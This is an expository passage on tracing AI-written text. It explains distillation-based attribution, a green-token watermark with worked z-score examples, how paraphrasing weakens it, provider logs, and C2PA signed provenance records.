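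*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) finds that a teacher is hard to identify from the finished student alone. Comparing the student with an earlier version of itself works better, because it shows which teacher's outputs the student has shifted toward. Even then, the candidate teachers may have learned from each other. A text that resembles Claude's writing might therefore come from Claude, from a model trained on Claude's answers, or from a model that shares a teacher with Claude. The difference hardly matters to a school that only wants to know whether a machine wrote an essay, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to hold one company responsible for a text.

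### Watermarks, logs and signed records

A provider that wants its text to be traceable doesn't have to rely on style. In the watermark of Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), which Schnell cites, a secret key marks a random share γ of the vocabulary as "green" at each step, and the model leans towards green tokens. Anyone with the key can count the green tokens G in a text of T tokens and compute

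z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

With γ at one half, someone who doesn't know the key should use about 100 green tokens in 200. A text with 130 has a z of 4.2, which happens by chance in about one in 90,000 human texts. This error rate comes from the randomness of the key, not from a collection of human writing, so it shouldn't rise when human style changes or when someone writes in a second language.

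A paraphrase weakens the watermark by replacing the tokens that carry it. If only a third of the excess green tokens survive, the text has 110 green tokens, z falls to 1.4, and one in 13 human texts would score as high. A longer text would partly make up for the loss. Cheng and colleagues measured large losses when they paraphrased watermarked text.

Watermarking requires the provider to change how its model picks words, keep the key secret and give people a way to check texts. It doesn't help with text from providers that don't take part. Distillation can also make it unclear which model wrote a watermarked text, because student models can learn their teacher's watermark, as they did in work cited by *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). Some providers may want students to inherit a mark. Xu and Robey (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, propose choosing tokens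 so that any model trained on the answers will carry a detectable mark.

A log needs no change to the text. The provider stores what its model writes and searches the store when someone submits a suspect passage. Krishna and colleagues proposed this as a defence against paraphrasing in the 2023 paper that introduced DIPPER. If the search compares meaning, a paraphrase should still match the stored original. The drawbacks are that the provider must keep its users' conversations and let outsiders query them in some form, and that short or common answers will match many people's writing. A log can also help with mixed authorship because it holds the request as well as the answer, so it would show if a student had pasted in a finished essay and asked for the grammar to be corrected.

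Signed records attach a document's history to the document. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group, published version 2.4 of its specification for these records in April 2026. Schnell notes that a valid signature doesn't prove the recorded history true or complete, and anyone can copy the words into a new file without the signature. People can also avoid watermarks, logs and signatures by running an open model, such as the base-model rewriter that Xu and colleagues released, on their own computers. Style may then be the only remaining evidence of where the text came from.
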